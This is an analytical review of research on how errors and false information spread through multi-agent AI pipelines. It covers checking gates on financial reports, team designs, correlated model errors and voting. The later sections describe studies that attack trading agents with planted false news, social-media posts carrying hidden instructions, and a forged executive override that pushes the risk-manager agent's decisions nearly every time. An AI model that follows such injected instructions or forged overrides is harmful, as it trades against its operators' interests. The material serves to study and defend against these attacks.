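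The writer turns the growth rate into prose, perhaps a sentence about costs rising by nearly a fifth and putting pressure on margins. The $71.2 billion may no longer appear. The writer may also add a new claim about why costs rose, to make sense of the increase.

Finally, the reviewer compares the paragraphs with one another. They agree because they are all based on the same wrong figure, so the reviewer approves the report.

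If a mistake scales every figure by the same factor, it disappears when the figures are divided by one another. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) records a case from weather forecasting in which an agent corrected half of a formula and forgot the other half, which inflated the average error it reported. The ratios and the tally of which forecast won were still right, and the agent found nothing wrong when it reviewed its work. Similarly, an agent that reads thousands of dollars as dollars throughout a filing would get every dollar amount wrong but still calculate the correct margins and growth rates.

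The altered Boeing figure is somewhat easier to detect than Singh and Pawar suggest when they call the alteration plausible for the industry. They don't name the year, but if it was 2022, the altered cost of $71.2 billion would exceed Boeing's revenue, which was $66.6 billion according to Engineering News' *Boeing announces mixed results for 2022* (2023). The gross margin (the share of revenue left after these costs) would fall from about 5% to minus 7%, a strong hint of an error for an analyst agent that computed it. But Boeing lost $5 billion that year, so a model might have accepted the negative margin as consistent with that loss. The 12.8% alteration is also smaller than the study's stated minimum of 15%, so the example may be an illustration and not one of the 346.

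### A check at the end and checks at every handoff

The study's main experiment added gates, which are checks at a handoff that can correct or stop a result before the next agent uses it. All four agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One version of the pipeline had no checks, one had a check after the reviewer, and one had gates at all three handoffs. The checks were ordinary programs that compared numbers without using a language model. When a gate found a wrong figure, it attached a correction and an instruction for the next agent to use it.

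| | No check | Check at the end | Gates at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered figures in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Altered figures corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Reports with no altered figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Report quality (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

With the gates, 96 of the 140 reports contained none of the altered figures, compared with 26 when there was no check.

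Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a pipeline's checks matters more than whether it has any. The experiment doesn't quite support this, because the final check ran after the last agent and was designed only to record what it found, not to change the report. The check therefore can't have caused the 2.3-point difference from the unchecked pipeline, which presumably reflects chance variation between runs. A final check that sent the report back to the researcher, or refused to release it, might have done much better. A late check that blocks a payment prevents the loss even if it can't determine the right amount.

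The same reasoning casts doubt on the quality scores. Reports with a check at the end scored 0.28 points higher than reports with no check, although the check didn't change their text. This gives a rough idea of how much the scores vary by chance. The gated reports scored 0.23 points below the unchecked ones, which is less than that variation. They scored 0.51 points below the reports with a check at the end, and the paper emphasises this comparison.

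Some loss of quality is probably real, however. In 87 of the 266 cases where a gate caught an altered figure, the next agent dropped the figure without replacing it with the correct one, leaving a gap in the report. The scoring was also biased against the gates, as Singh and Pawar acknowledge, because the evaluator judged internal consistency without access to the true values. A fluent report built on the false $71.2 billion would therefore score better than an accurate one with a gap.

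### Why the gates' misses don't multiply

Singh and Pawar also offer a mathematical model, a Markov chain. In such a model, the chance of moving to the next state depends only on the current state. The states here are raw fact, derived figure, narrative and invisible. For each gate, the model has an escape rate, meaning the share of altered figures that the gate didn't catch. The rates are 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%, and their product is supposed to predict how many errors get through:

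0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 10.6%

The paper compares this with the 16.2% of figures that survived and attributes the difference to formatting. For example, a gate can fail to match "$71.2 billion" with "71.2B".

That is the wrong comparison. A product of escape rates estimates the share of errors that get past every gate, and the study measured this share directly. At least one gate caught 76.9% of the altered figures, so 23.1% passed all three undetected, more than twice the predicted share. (Fewer survived to the final report because some of the undetected figures dropped out or changed along the way.)

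The first gate caught 75.4% by itself, and the other two together added 1.5 points, or about five figures. Under the model, they should have caught about 48 of the roughly 85 figures that got past the first gate, so the misses are not independent. This makes sense if all the gates use the same matching program, because a number in a format the program can't read at the first handoff will often be in that format at the second.

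The escape rates have another problem. Judging by the published margins of error, each rate is a share of all 346 figures, including those that had already left the text. The later gates had fewer altered figures to find:

| Gate | Altered figures still in the text | Caught by this gate | Caught, as a share of those in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the researcher | 96.8% | 75.4% | 78% |
| After the analyst | 70.2% | 51.7% | 74% |
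| After the writer | 24.6% | 10.7% | 43% |

The last column is a simple division that assumes the gates and the presence counts track the same numbers. On that assumption, the gate after the writer caught 43% of the wrong figures still present. The paper's 89.3% escape rate makes that gate look nearly useless because it counts every figure that had already disappeared as an escape. Errors in prose do seem harder to catch, but by much less than the model implies.

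This bears on the paper's advice to focus spending on the first gate and skip the last. Although the first gate flagged 75.4% of the altered figures, 70.2% were still in the analyst's output, so the analyst must have repeated many figures that already carried a correction. The second gate flagged most of these again, and only 24.6% remained after the writer. The repeated warning may explain much of this drop, even though the second gate found almost nothing new. Running the pipeline with only the first gate would show whether it does, but none of the study's three versions has that setup.

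The model forecasts 8–12% survival for longer pipelines with six agents and gates throughout, but this forecast depends on the same multiplication and deserves little weight. The drop from 60.7% to 16.2% was measured and doesn't depend on the model.

### What the gates had to compare with

The gates worked as well as they did because they could compare each figure with a trusted value already matched to the right item, company and year. Singh and Pawar describe them as tools that retrieve evidence and match figures against reference values. Of the 266 figures that the gates rejected, only one was correct.

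A company analysing real filings has the filings but not a list of correct values. To build one, an agent or program has to find the right line in the right document, which is the researcher's job and may be where the error entered. In procurement, building such a list may be impossible because a supplier's quote for a custom part may be the only record of its price.

The kind of error matters too. The altered dollar amounts in the experiment were wrong by at least 15%, and the gates accepted anything within 2% of the reference. A real agent's mistakes often look different. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) put three current models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) through a pipeline that retrieves passages, extracts figures, calculates and writes a short report. The 540 questions cover 2,163 documents from the SEC's database. One question asks how many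 shares of the games company Take-Two Interactive the investment group Point72 held at the end of 2022. The group held 2,854,645, but GPT-6 Astra answered 256, a number that appears in a filing as the holding of one firm in the group.

The models in the benchmark rarely miscopied a number. Depending on the model, 95–99% of the scorable claims matched the digits in the source or followed correctly from them, and 85–95% also referred to the right company, item, period and unit. Among the claims that failed any check, 68–82% passed the digit check but referred to the wrong company, item, period or unit. The scoring rules inflate that share somewhat by counting a correct calculation from the wrong inputs as this kind of error. Without those cases, the share is 54–72%. On questions about a group's combined holdings, fewer than half of the claims had the right meaning, though only nine groups were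 suitable for the test.

A gate that only searches the filing for "256" would find it and let the answer through. Singh and Pawar's gates would reject the answer if given the correct holding, but supplying that holding takes a lot of work. Zhu and colleagues needed 216 rules to derive their reference answers, and 194 of those were their own design choices, where another reasonable choice would have changed some of the answers.

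## Do more agents correct errors or multiply them?

When a firm has no trusted value to check a figure against, it can add another agent to redo the work or review it. Extra agents have removed many errors in some experiments, but in others they have made no difference or made results worse. Much depends on whether the task splits into separate parts and whether the extra agent has information the first one lacked.

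### What the 17-fold figure measures

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the independent design, several agents work separately and an aggregator joins their answers without comparing them or taking a vote. In the centralized design, an orchestrator assigns the work and cross-checks the results. In the decentralized design, the agents debate one another. The hybrid design combines an orchestrator with some direct exchange between agents.

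The study covered 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. The models were GPT-5 and its mini and nano versions, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5. Each team had the same total token budget as the single agent, so each agent on a team had fewer tokens for reasoning.

The paper reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and that central coordination holds this to 4.4 times. The single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks on average, so a team that failed every task would fail only 1.9 times as often. The 17.2 figure therefore cannot be a ratio of failure rates.

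The paper has two measures of amplification. The task-level measure is the ordinary one:

task-level amplification = team's failure rate ÷ single agent's failure rate

The 17.2 figure is an estimate, based on the tokens in the agents' logs, of the extra work caused by coordination failures between agents.

| Design | Tasks solved | Task-level amplification | Trace-level amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
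| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The task-level column gives ratios of average failure rates, which the paper puts at about 1.1 to 1.3. The independent design is clearly the worst, but by 18% rather than a factor of 17. The trace-level figures don't rank the designs by success, since the decentralized teams solved the most tasks with the second-highest amplification. In the paper's statistical model, trace-level amplification had no significant effect by itself, and the paper concludes that efficiency and overhead explain the differences better.

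A theorem in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives another reason not to read 17.2 as a failure rate, although the paper quotes that figure alongside the theorem. If *n* equally reliable agents make independent errors and a single error spoils the result, the team can fail at most *n* times as often as one agent. The teams in the main experiment had no more than four agents, so under these assumptions they could fail at most four times as often.

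### Why teams did well in finance and badly in Minecraft

The averages combine very different results across tasks. On Finance Agent, a benchmark of entry-level analyst work, the single agent scored 34.9% and the centralized team 63.1%. The independent team also beat the single agent, with about 55%, even though it supposedly amplifies errors 17-fold. On PlanCraft, which tests planning in the video game Minecraft, the single agent scored 56.8%, the centralized team 28.2% and the independent team 17.0%.

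Kim and colleagues looked at the logs to find out why. In the finance tasks, the single agent searched for news, then filings, and then followed one lead after another without searching broadly enough. In the multi-agent setup, one agent covered regulatory news, one covered filings and one covered the effect on operations. These parts of the work hardly depend on one another, so a poor news search doesn't stop another agent from finding the right revenue figure.

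Making a wall in Minecraft requires looking up the recipe, placing six blocks and crafting. The team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the crafting needed an agent, and the agents' messages to each other took tokens that the single agent could use for reasoning.

Procurement contains both kinds of task. Agents can easily divide the work of collecting quotes from eight suppliers, but selecting a quote, drafting the order and matching the invoice must happen in sequence because each step depends on the one before. The same team could therefore help with collecting quotes but make the later steps worse, although the study tested neither.

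The effect also depends on the type of error. Central coordination cut the rate of omitted context to 8.3%, from a baseline of 15.8–25.2%, but cut accumulated numerical errors only to 18.3%, from 20.9–24.1%. Hybrid teams raised numerical errors to 26.4% as rounding errors passed between agents, which is discouraging for pipelines that end in a payment.

The researchers also find that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. There are exceptions on both sides of that threshold. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, a centralized team did worse than a single agent that scored only 34.4%, while on a benchmark of office tasks, debate raised the score from 62.9% to 66.4%. If the pattern holds, the large gain in finance may shrink as models improve. The follow-up test on newer models covered only web browsing, so it doesn't show whether this will happen.

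### Repairs and new mistakes in a chain of three

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, counted how often later agents corrected a wrong answer (a repair) or replaced a right answer with a wrong one (a harm). A planner proposes an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor solves the question after seeing the proposal, and a critic reviews both answers. Barrak tested eight arrangements of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of Claude Sonnet (the paper names both 3.5 and 4).

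| Model | Repairs as executor | Harms as executor | Repairs as critic | Harms as critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.27% | 0.25% | 2.66% | 0.25% |
| Claude Sonnet | 10.01% | 0.25% | 3.04% | 1.90% |
| GPT-4o | 2.28% | 1.33% | 5.20% | 0.89% |

These rates are misleadingly small because they are shares of all questions, including those with nothing to repair. Barrak also describes them as totals for all experiments, but they correspond to whole numbers of questions only for AGIEval, a set of 263 exam-style questions.

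Converting the results back to counts shows that planners gave 377 wrong answers out of 2,104 across the eight arrangements. Executors corrected 101 of these but made 11 correct answers wrong. Critics then corrected 78 and made 19 wrong, leaving 228 wrong answers. This matches the paper's accuracy table for AGIEval.

The two extra agents removed about 40% of the errors and repaired six answers for every one they harmed. Each stage repaired about 27% of the wrong answers it received. These repairs were useful, but most wrong answers got past each check, even though an agent could redo the whole question. At least 198 of the 228 remaining errors started with the planner, so the choice of planner mattered a great deal. GPT-4o was wrong 40.5% of the time in that role, and Gemini 7.4%. Gemini's low repair rates partly reflect how few errors it had to repair, since as executor it received its own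 output in two of its three arrangements.

The paper's main recommendation is a structured handoff, which passes each answer on in a consistent, validated format. On a set of programming questions, this raised the accuracy of an all-Claude chain of agents from 61.4% to 97.6%. But Claude planners in the structured version were already right 96.1% of the time before any handoff, so most of the 36-point gain must come from something other than the handoff, perhaps the prompt or the way the software read the answers.

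A chain also has to beat its best member working alone. Gemini by itself scored 92.4% on AGIEval, and a chain of three Geminis scored 93.5%, a difference of three questions.

### Fewer unsupported claims, but less accuracy

Jamshidi and colleagues, whose unsupported-claim score fell along the chain, also measured factual accuracy, which slipped from 0.789 to 0.769. They tracked what happened to individual claims between one agent and the next:

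| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| Weakened | 19.4% |
| Kept as it was | 21.3% |
| Made worse | 7.3% |
| Deleted | 11.4% |
| True claim spoiled or removed | 3.8% |
| Changed in some other way | 1.6% |

Corrections were far more common than amplification. But deleting a false claim also improves the score without supplying the true one.

The main experiment also changes the model with each added agent, so the effects of the two can't be separated. The paper's averages for each model match its averages for each position, which shows that GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. Some of the improvement may be due to Llama making fewer unsupported claims.

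A smaller test that varied the order helps to separate the two. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.418 when it went first and 0.326 or 0.338 when it went last. On that comparison, seeing earlier answers lowers the score by 0.08 or 0.09, so the benefit looks real but smaller than the 0.15 in the main experiment. The topics were also well documented, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, so later agents may have corrected some mistakes from memory.

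### Four designs on the same filings

The most relevant comparison for financial pipelines is by Kulkarni and Kulkarni, who tested their four topologies on 10,000 SEC filings. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, so the results predate the current generation of models. Each filing had 25 fields to extract. The F1 score in the table combines the share of extracted values that are right with the share of required values that the system finds. These are the results for Claude, which was the most accurate model with every design:

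| Design | F1 | Filings with all 25 fields right | Cost per filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.903 | 64.8% | $0.187 |
| Parallel agents with a merge | 0.914 | 67.2% | $0.221 |
| Supervisor and workers | 0.929 | 71.8% | $0.261 |
| Verifying agent with correction loop | 0.943 | 75.8% | $0.430 |

The designs came out in the same order for all five models, which makes the ranking fairly convincing. Even the best system got at least one field wrong in about a quarter of the filings. Replacing Mixtral with Claude in the simple chain raised F1 from 0.812 to 0.903, a bigger gain than any change of design produced. The study has no single-agent baseline, so we can't tell from it whether any of these teams beats one agent.

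The optimized supervisor design that the paper recommends is less accurate and cheaper than claimed. According to the paper, it recovers 89% of the correction loop's gain at 1.15 times the cost of the chain. But the paper's table lists an F1 of 0.924 at $0.148 per filing, which is about half the gain at 0.79 times the cost.

Kulkarni and Kulkarni examined 125 errors from each design by hand and found that one design can correct some kinds of error and multiply others. Mistakes of unit or scale, such as reading thousands as millions, made up 14.7% of the chain's errors but only 4.2% of the correction loop's. Ambiguous wording in the filing accounted for 3.0% of the chain's errors and 39.3% of the correction loop's. The loop could switch back and forth between two readings and sometimes settle on the less likely one.

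If the gap between F1 and 1 is treated as a rough error rate, the loop's total errors fell from 9.7% to 5.7% of fields, but mistakes over ambiguous wording rose from about 0.3% to 2.2%. The fall in total errors therefore explains only part of the increase in ambiguous wording's share of errors.

Coordination also creates failures that a single agent can't have. MAST, a widely used taxonomy that Cemri, Pan and colleagues published in 2025, lists 14 ways multi-agent systems fail and treats misalignment between agents as a separate category from poor specification and poor verification. In the financial comparison, conflicts, deadlocks and corrupted messages caused none of the errors in the chain, 8.1% in the parallel design, 12.4% in the supervisor design and 14.2% in the correction loop.

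The loop's advantage also disappeared under heavy load. With fixed hardware and 50,000 filings a day, time limits cut corrections short, and the loop became less accurate than the supervisor design. At 100,000 a day, it was the least accurate of the four designs. A firm that tests its checks on a quiet day could overestimate how well they work at the end of the quarter.

### What a majority vote assumes

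Another way to use extra agents is to have several answer the same question and take the majority view. Suppose three analyst agents each decide whether a supplier's certificate is valid, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two are wrong or all three are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The vote lowers the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. But if all three agents look up the certificate in the same supplier register, which is wrong 10% of the time, and accurately report what it contains, they will always give the same answer. The error rate of the vote is then 10% again.

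Partial dependence also makes voting much less effective. If the shared register is wrong 5% of the time and each agent's own mistakes bring its total error rate to 10%, the majority is wrong about 5.8% of the time, because the vote removes most of the agents' separate mistakes but none of the shared ones.

A unanimous verdict is therefore wrong about one time in 730 when errors are independent, but one time in ten with the shared register. Someone who sees only the three votes can't tell which case applies.

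False consensus is agreement among agents on a wrong answer because they share a source, share a model or defer to one another. When data is falsified, a shared source is the most serious of these causes. Three models that accurately read the same forged certificate will all copy the same false date, so improving their reading accuracy won't help.

Deference can produce the same result even when agents have different sources. If the second and third analysts see the first one's verdict and adopt it, the error rate is again 10%. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that large models agreed almost completely and corrected very few errors, while small models stayed more independent. The paper suggests that capable models write more persuasive reasons, which makes other agents more likely to follow them.

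Barrak's executors and critics saw the earlier answers and still corrected about a quarter of the errors, so agents don't always defer to what came before. But they were checking exam questions, which they could work through themselves. A reviewer that sees only another agent's summary of a supplier has much less evidence for spotting errors.

### How often different models make the same mistake

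Using models from different developers does less to make errors independent than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another, plus 20 models that rated résumés. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time.

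Some of the overlap arises because the models are related. Two Llama models from Meta gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 did so on 99.87% of theirs, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so upgrading every agent in a team may reduce the number of errors but increase the share that the agents have in common.

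An earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found that 160 of its more than 12,000 questions were answered wrong by all 37 models. If the models had guessed at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular wrong answer to such a question. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same pattern in a newer test. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. Weak members alone wouldn't explain this result, because if 15 models were each right only 70% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 95% of the time.

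At least one of the 15 models had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. So on at least 14.1% of the questions, the majority was wrong but at least one model was right. A firm that sent every split vote to a person would have caught all of these errors, but it would also have sent along many questions that the majority got right.

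## How does false market information reach a trade?

Trading agents read news and social media, where almost anyone can publish. If one agent accepts a false report, the error can pass through the rest of the pipeline and lead to a decision to buy or sell. Researchers can test this more easily than fraud in procurement or insurance because they can run the same trading system on historical prices, with and without the false report, and compare the results.

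False news was moving markets before language models existed. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes how hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account in April 2013 to post a false report of explosions at the White House. Within three minutes, the S&P 500 index of large American companies had lost an estimated $136 billion in value. Some retail brokers now let customers connect AI agents that place orders, so an agent may trade on such a report before a person sees it.

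### When a tenth of the sources are false

*Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on a pipeline modelled on TradingAgents, with analysts, debating researchers, a trader and a risk manager that makes the final decision. Each day, the pipeline chose whether to buy, sell or hold an asset. The tests covered Bitcoin and the shares of Microsoft, Nvidia, Tesla and Apple over the 61 trading days from January to March 2026, or 305 asset-days in total. The models' training data ends before that period, so it couldn't have included the prices that followed each decision.

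The attacker has a target, either BUY or SELL, and the attack success rate counts only the days on which the pipeline would otherwise have done something else:

attack success rate = decisions moved to the target ÷ decisions not already at the target

This left 225 eligible asset-days for SELL and 183 for BUY. False news articles moved 21.8% of the eligible decisions to SELL, or about 49 of them, which is 16% of all 305. These are the rates with GPT-4.1 as the main model:

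| What the attacker tampers with | Agent affected | Moved to SELL | Moved to BUY |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles (false stories) | News analyst | 21.8% | 19.1% |
| Social-media posts (hidden instructions) | Social-media analyst | 29.8% | 24.0% |
| One researcher's instructions | Researcher | 41.9% | 53.3% |
| The trader's objective | Trader | 18.0% | 13.8% |
| The risk manager's input (a forged override) | Risk manager | 95.5% | 98.9% |

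For the first two attacks, the attacker only needs to publish on the web. In these attacks, one in ten items the analyst reads is false or contains hidden instructions. The other three attacks require access to the pipeline.

Na and colleagues decline to rank the roles by these rates, although the risk manager looks like the weakest agent. Each role faced a different kind of attack, and the attackers had different levels of access. The risk manager's attacker had inside access and forged an order from a senior executive, and the risk manager is the only agent whose answer nobody reviews. Another agent in the same position might have given in just as often. To find out which role is weakest, researchers would have to try the same attack on each role and vary which one decides last.

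The result still shows that an attacker who controls the final decision agent can override all the earlier analysis and debate. In this pipeline, that agent was the risk manager, which was also the safety check, so compromising it removed the check and gave the attacker control of the decision. By contrast, replacing the trader's objective changed fewer than a fifth of the eligible decisions. An uncompromised risk manager came after the trader and may have rejected some of its proposals, although the researchers didn't test this separately.

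Some of the lower success rates may include ordinary variation. When the researchers repeated parts of the experiment, the rates differed by 4.2 points on average between runs. They don't report how often a decision changes when the pipeline runs again without an attack. Wang and Saxena ran that control on their own, simpler trading agent and found no changes in 150 runs, but a pipeline that makes about ten model calls per decision has more opportunities to vary.

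Increasing the share of false articles had surprisingly little further effect. With BUY as the target, false articles moved 19.1% of decisions when they made up a tenth of the news, 28.4% at four-tenths and 30.6% at eight-tenths. The other analysts and the later agents presumably account for much of the resistance, since at eight-tenths the news analyst was reading mostly false articles.

The choice of asset mattered more. False good news moved 54.5% of the eligible decisions on Microsoft to BUY but only 4.9% of those on Tesla, a stock the pipeline never bought when it wasn't attacked. False bad news moved 10.3% for Microsoft and 56.2% for Tesla. Na and colleagues conclude from the pooled figures that most attacks are slightly harder in the direction the system already leans. For individual stocks, attacks mostly seem easier in that direction. Nvidia resembles Microsoft, and only Apple fits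 the pooled conclusion. Tesla accounts for a third of the days eligible for BUY, which lowers the pooled BUY rate. Some of these percentages come from as few as 16 days, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

### Why a vote stopped false sell signals but not false buy signals

The researchers then reduced the pipeline to three analysts, covering prices, social media and news, and connected them in four ways. In the voting design, a majority of the three decides. In the central design, one agent combines their reports and decides. The chain passes its context from one analyst to the next before the decision. In the hybrid design, the analysts revise their reports after reading one another's, and a final agent averages the results. With GPT-4.1 and one false channel, the success rates were:

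| Design | False news, to SELL | False news, to BUY | Hidden instructions, to SELL | Hidden instructions, to BUY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.7% | 44.2% | 1.6% | 51.2% |
| Hybrid | 1.7% | 14.2% | 4.1% | 28.1% |
| Chain | 5.2% | 41.6% | 10.5% | 44.8% |
| Central | 5.6% | 23.6% | 21.0% | 33.2% |

Voting produced both the lowest and the highest rates in the table. An attacker who controls one vote of three needs one more, and an honest analyst can supply it. On 44.6% of the days eligible for BUY, at least one honest analyst already favoured buying, so a single false vote completed the majority. Without an attack, the voting system sold only once in 305 asset-days, so honest votes for SELL were evidently rare and a false vote for SELL almost always lost. This protection came from the honest analysts' opinions that quarter. In a more pessimistic market, false votes for SELL might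 well have succeeded more often than false votes for BUY.

A successful attack of this kind would also be hard to spot afterwards, because the record would show two analysts agreeing, one of which had reached its view honestly.

When the attacker controlled two of the three channels, the success rate towards BUY rose to 68.7%. Two votes are a majority, so the attack would have worked every day if false content always persuaded the analyst who read it. It worked on only about 44% of the days when a single false channel had not been enough. Analysts seem to accept false good news more readily when the day's other evidence is also good, which fits the results for Microsoft and Tesla.

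The second model family, Qwen3, gave less consistent results. False news moved 29.0% of its decisions to SELL in the hybrid design, which had been one of the safest with GPT-4.1, and 16.7% in the central one. The hybrid rate was higher perhaps because the analysts spread the false story to one another while revising their reports. Qwen3 also bought so often without an attack that it left only 45 to 106 asset-days, depending on the design, on which an attack could change the decision to BUY.

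Na and colleagues summarise the designs with a simple score for how well a false signal should survive:

score = (1 − *p*) ÷ (1 + *k*)

Here *k* is the number of extra stages that combine reports before the decision, and *p* is 1 if the agents vote and 0 otherwise. The score is 1 for the central design, 0.5 for the chain, 0.33 for the hybrid and 0 for voting. Its correlation with the average success rate was 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.88 for Qwen3, but each correlation is based on only four points, and the researchers devised the score after seeing the results. Across individual runs, the correlation was only 0.18. The results of the attacks towards BUY also contradict the score of 0 for voting.

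All four team designs resisted the attacks better than a single agent with the same model and inputs. On average, the three attacks pushing towards BUY succeeded 70.2% of the time against a single GPT-4.1 agent and 29.1–48.1% against the teams. With Qwen3, they succeeded 87.9% of the time against the single agent and 60.1–82.2% against the teams. But one of the three attacks replaces an agent's objective, which corrupts one of three analysts in a team but the entire system in the single-agent baseline. The paper gives only the combined rate for the single agent, so the teams' advantage against false news alone could be smaller.

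### Tracking a false belief from analyst to coordinator

A change in the final decision shows that an attack got through, but not how much each agent weakened it. In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured this weakening by recording numerical forecasts at two points in a pipeline. Three analysts covered social media, company fundamentals and news. A coordinator combined their reports, and a risk controller and an execution step followed. The attacker could only add posts to the social-media feed.

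For each agent, the researchers compared its forecast for the share with the forecast it made on the same day without the attack:

belief shift = average of (forecast under attack − forecast without attack)

A negative number means that the agent became more pessimistic. In the main test, every false post was negative about Apple, and the researchers varied the share of false posts among those the analyst read. The pipeline ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024:

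| Share of posts that are false | 15% | 30% | 45% | 60% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief shift, social-media analyst | −0.78 | −1.08 | −1.20 | −1.29 | −1.41 |
| Belief shift, coordinator | −0.41 | −0.54 | −0.54 | −0.64 | −0.59 |
| Change in the month's return (percentage points) | −0.6 | −3.2 | −3.6 | −4.3 | −4.4 |

The first 15% of false posts caused more than half of the analyst's total shift, so the effect levels off, as it did for false articles in the other study. The coordinator moved about half as far as the analyst, so it damped some of the shift. But a coordinator that gave three analysts equal weight would have moved only a third as far, so this coordinator seems to have given extra weight to the one analyst that was wrong.

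A second attacker posted positive and negative messages at random. The posts made the forecasts more optimistic, even though they should roughly cancel out. The coordinator's forecast shifted more than the analyst's at every dose (+0.36 against +0.28 at the highest), so coordinators don't always dampen what they receive. The effect on returns was small. With Qwen2.5-7B instead, the same random posts made the analyst more pessimistic.

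The researchers also compared several ways of arranging the agents. The ranges below cover all five doses of negative posts:

| Design | Belief shift at the last step | Change in the month's return (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | −1.15 to −1.49 | −5.2 to −6.2 |
| One coordinator | −0.41 to −0.64 | −0.6 to −4.4 |
| Two coordinators that consult each other | −0.28 to −0.50 | −0.3 to −2.4 |
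| One optimistic and one pessimistic coordinator | −0.40 to −0.59 | −0.1 to −1.3 |
| Three coordinators comparing sources in pairs | −0.31 to −0.41 | +0.1 to −1.1 |
| TradingAgents | −0.15 to −0.25 | −1.7 to −2.1 |

The last two coordinator designs were meant as defences, and they lost the least money. In the pairwise design, one coordinator compares fundamentals with social media, another compares social media with news, and the third compares news with fundamentals. A final coordinator then combines the three views. The design seems to work mainly by reserving part of the decision for agents that never relied on the false posts. The third coordinator barely shifted, by 0.04 at most, because neither of its sources was under attack. Sua and colleagues say the final coordinator plays down extreme views, but its shift is almost exactly the average of the other three at low doses and only a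 little smaller at high doses.

It is harder to explain why the design with an optimist and a pessimist lost much less money than the ordinary coordinator. Its final belief shifted about as far as the ordinary coordinator's, and further than that of either agent feeding it. On 5 November 2021, however, the same negative posts left the ordinary pair of coordinators pessimistic, while the optimist and the pessimist together came out close to neutral, which means holding. The size of a shift probably matters less than whether it pushes the forecast far enough to change a trade.

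The evidence against single agents is also weaker than the table suggests. With Qwen2.5-7B and 75% false posts, the ordinary team of analysts and one coordinator lost 6.1 points of return, while the single agent lost 4.7. The two defensive designs still performed well under those conditions.

The study covers one stock from 1 November to 1 December 2021. The researchers argue that adding more stocks or months would mainly reduce the uncertainty without changing how false beliefs spread. The large differences between Microsoft and Tesla in the other study make that hard to accept. The researchers also assume that the false posts reach the analyst, so the results don't show how often a real filter would let them through.

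Their main measure of trading performance, the Sharpe ratio, is unreliable over a month. It divides the average daily return by how much returns vary, then scales the result to a year. With about 21 trading days, the ratio's typical sampling error is roughly √(252 ÷ 21), or 3.5. Comparing two runs on the same prices removes some of that error, but the results are still strange. The ratio rose under attack at every dose for both defensive designs, by up to 5.5. For TradingAgents it rose by 7.8 at the lowest dose, even though the system's return fell by 2.1 points, because the attack made the system more cautious and its returns steadier. The tables above leave out the Sharpe ratios because changes in return are easier to interpret.

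### Where the experiments agree and where they conflict

Both studies find that one false source among several usually does less damage than the same source feeding a single agent, and that the first false items do the most harm. Their conclusions sound further apart. Na and colleagues write that no architecture is inherently robust, while Sua and colleagues report designs that reduce an attack's effect.

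Much of this difference comes from the direction of the attack. Sua and colleagues tested a one-sided campaign only with negative posts. In the other study, teams using GPT-4.1 also resisted false signals to sell best, while false signals to buy got through far more often. Nobody has yet tested the optimist-pessimist and pairwise designs against a campaign of false good news, which is what someone trying to inflate a share price would publish.

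Wang and Saxena add a third comparison and reach a different ranking. They gave the same kinds of false market information to a single GPT-4o-mini trading agent and to three teams, using eight shares. They counted an attack as successful if the decision changed at all, even if not in the way the attacker wanted. The single agent changed its decision in 75% of runs. A chain of news analyst, risk evaluator and trader did so in 28%, and a debate among three analysts followed by a trader did so in 74%. The third team, which they call a star, has three analysts reporting to an aggregator, which passes a summary to the trader. Its decision changed in 9% of runs.

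A more passive team could look safer than it is, since a trader that always holds can't be fooled into trading. The researchers also scored each team against its own decisions without an attack. The results were 31% for the chain, 10% for the star and 84% for the debate. But only one stock in eight led to a trade without an attack, so this check could miss a modest difference in caution.

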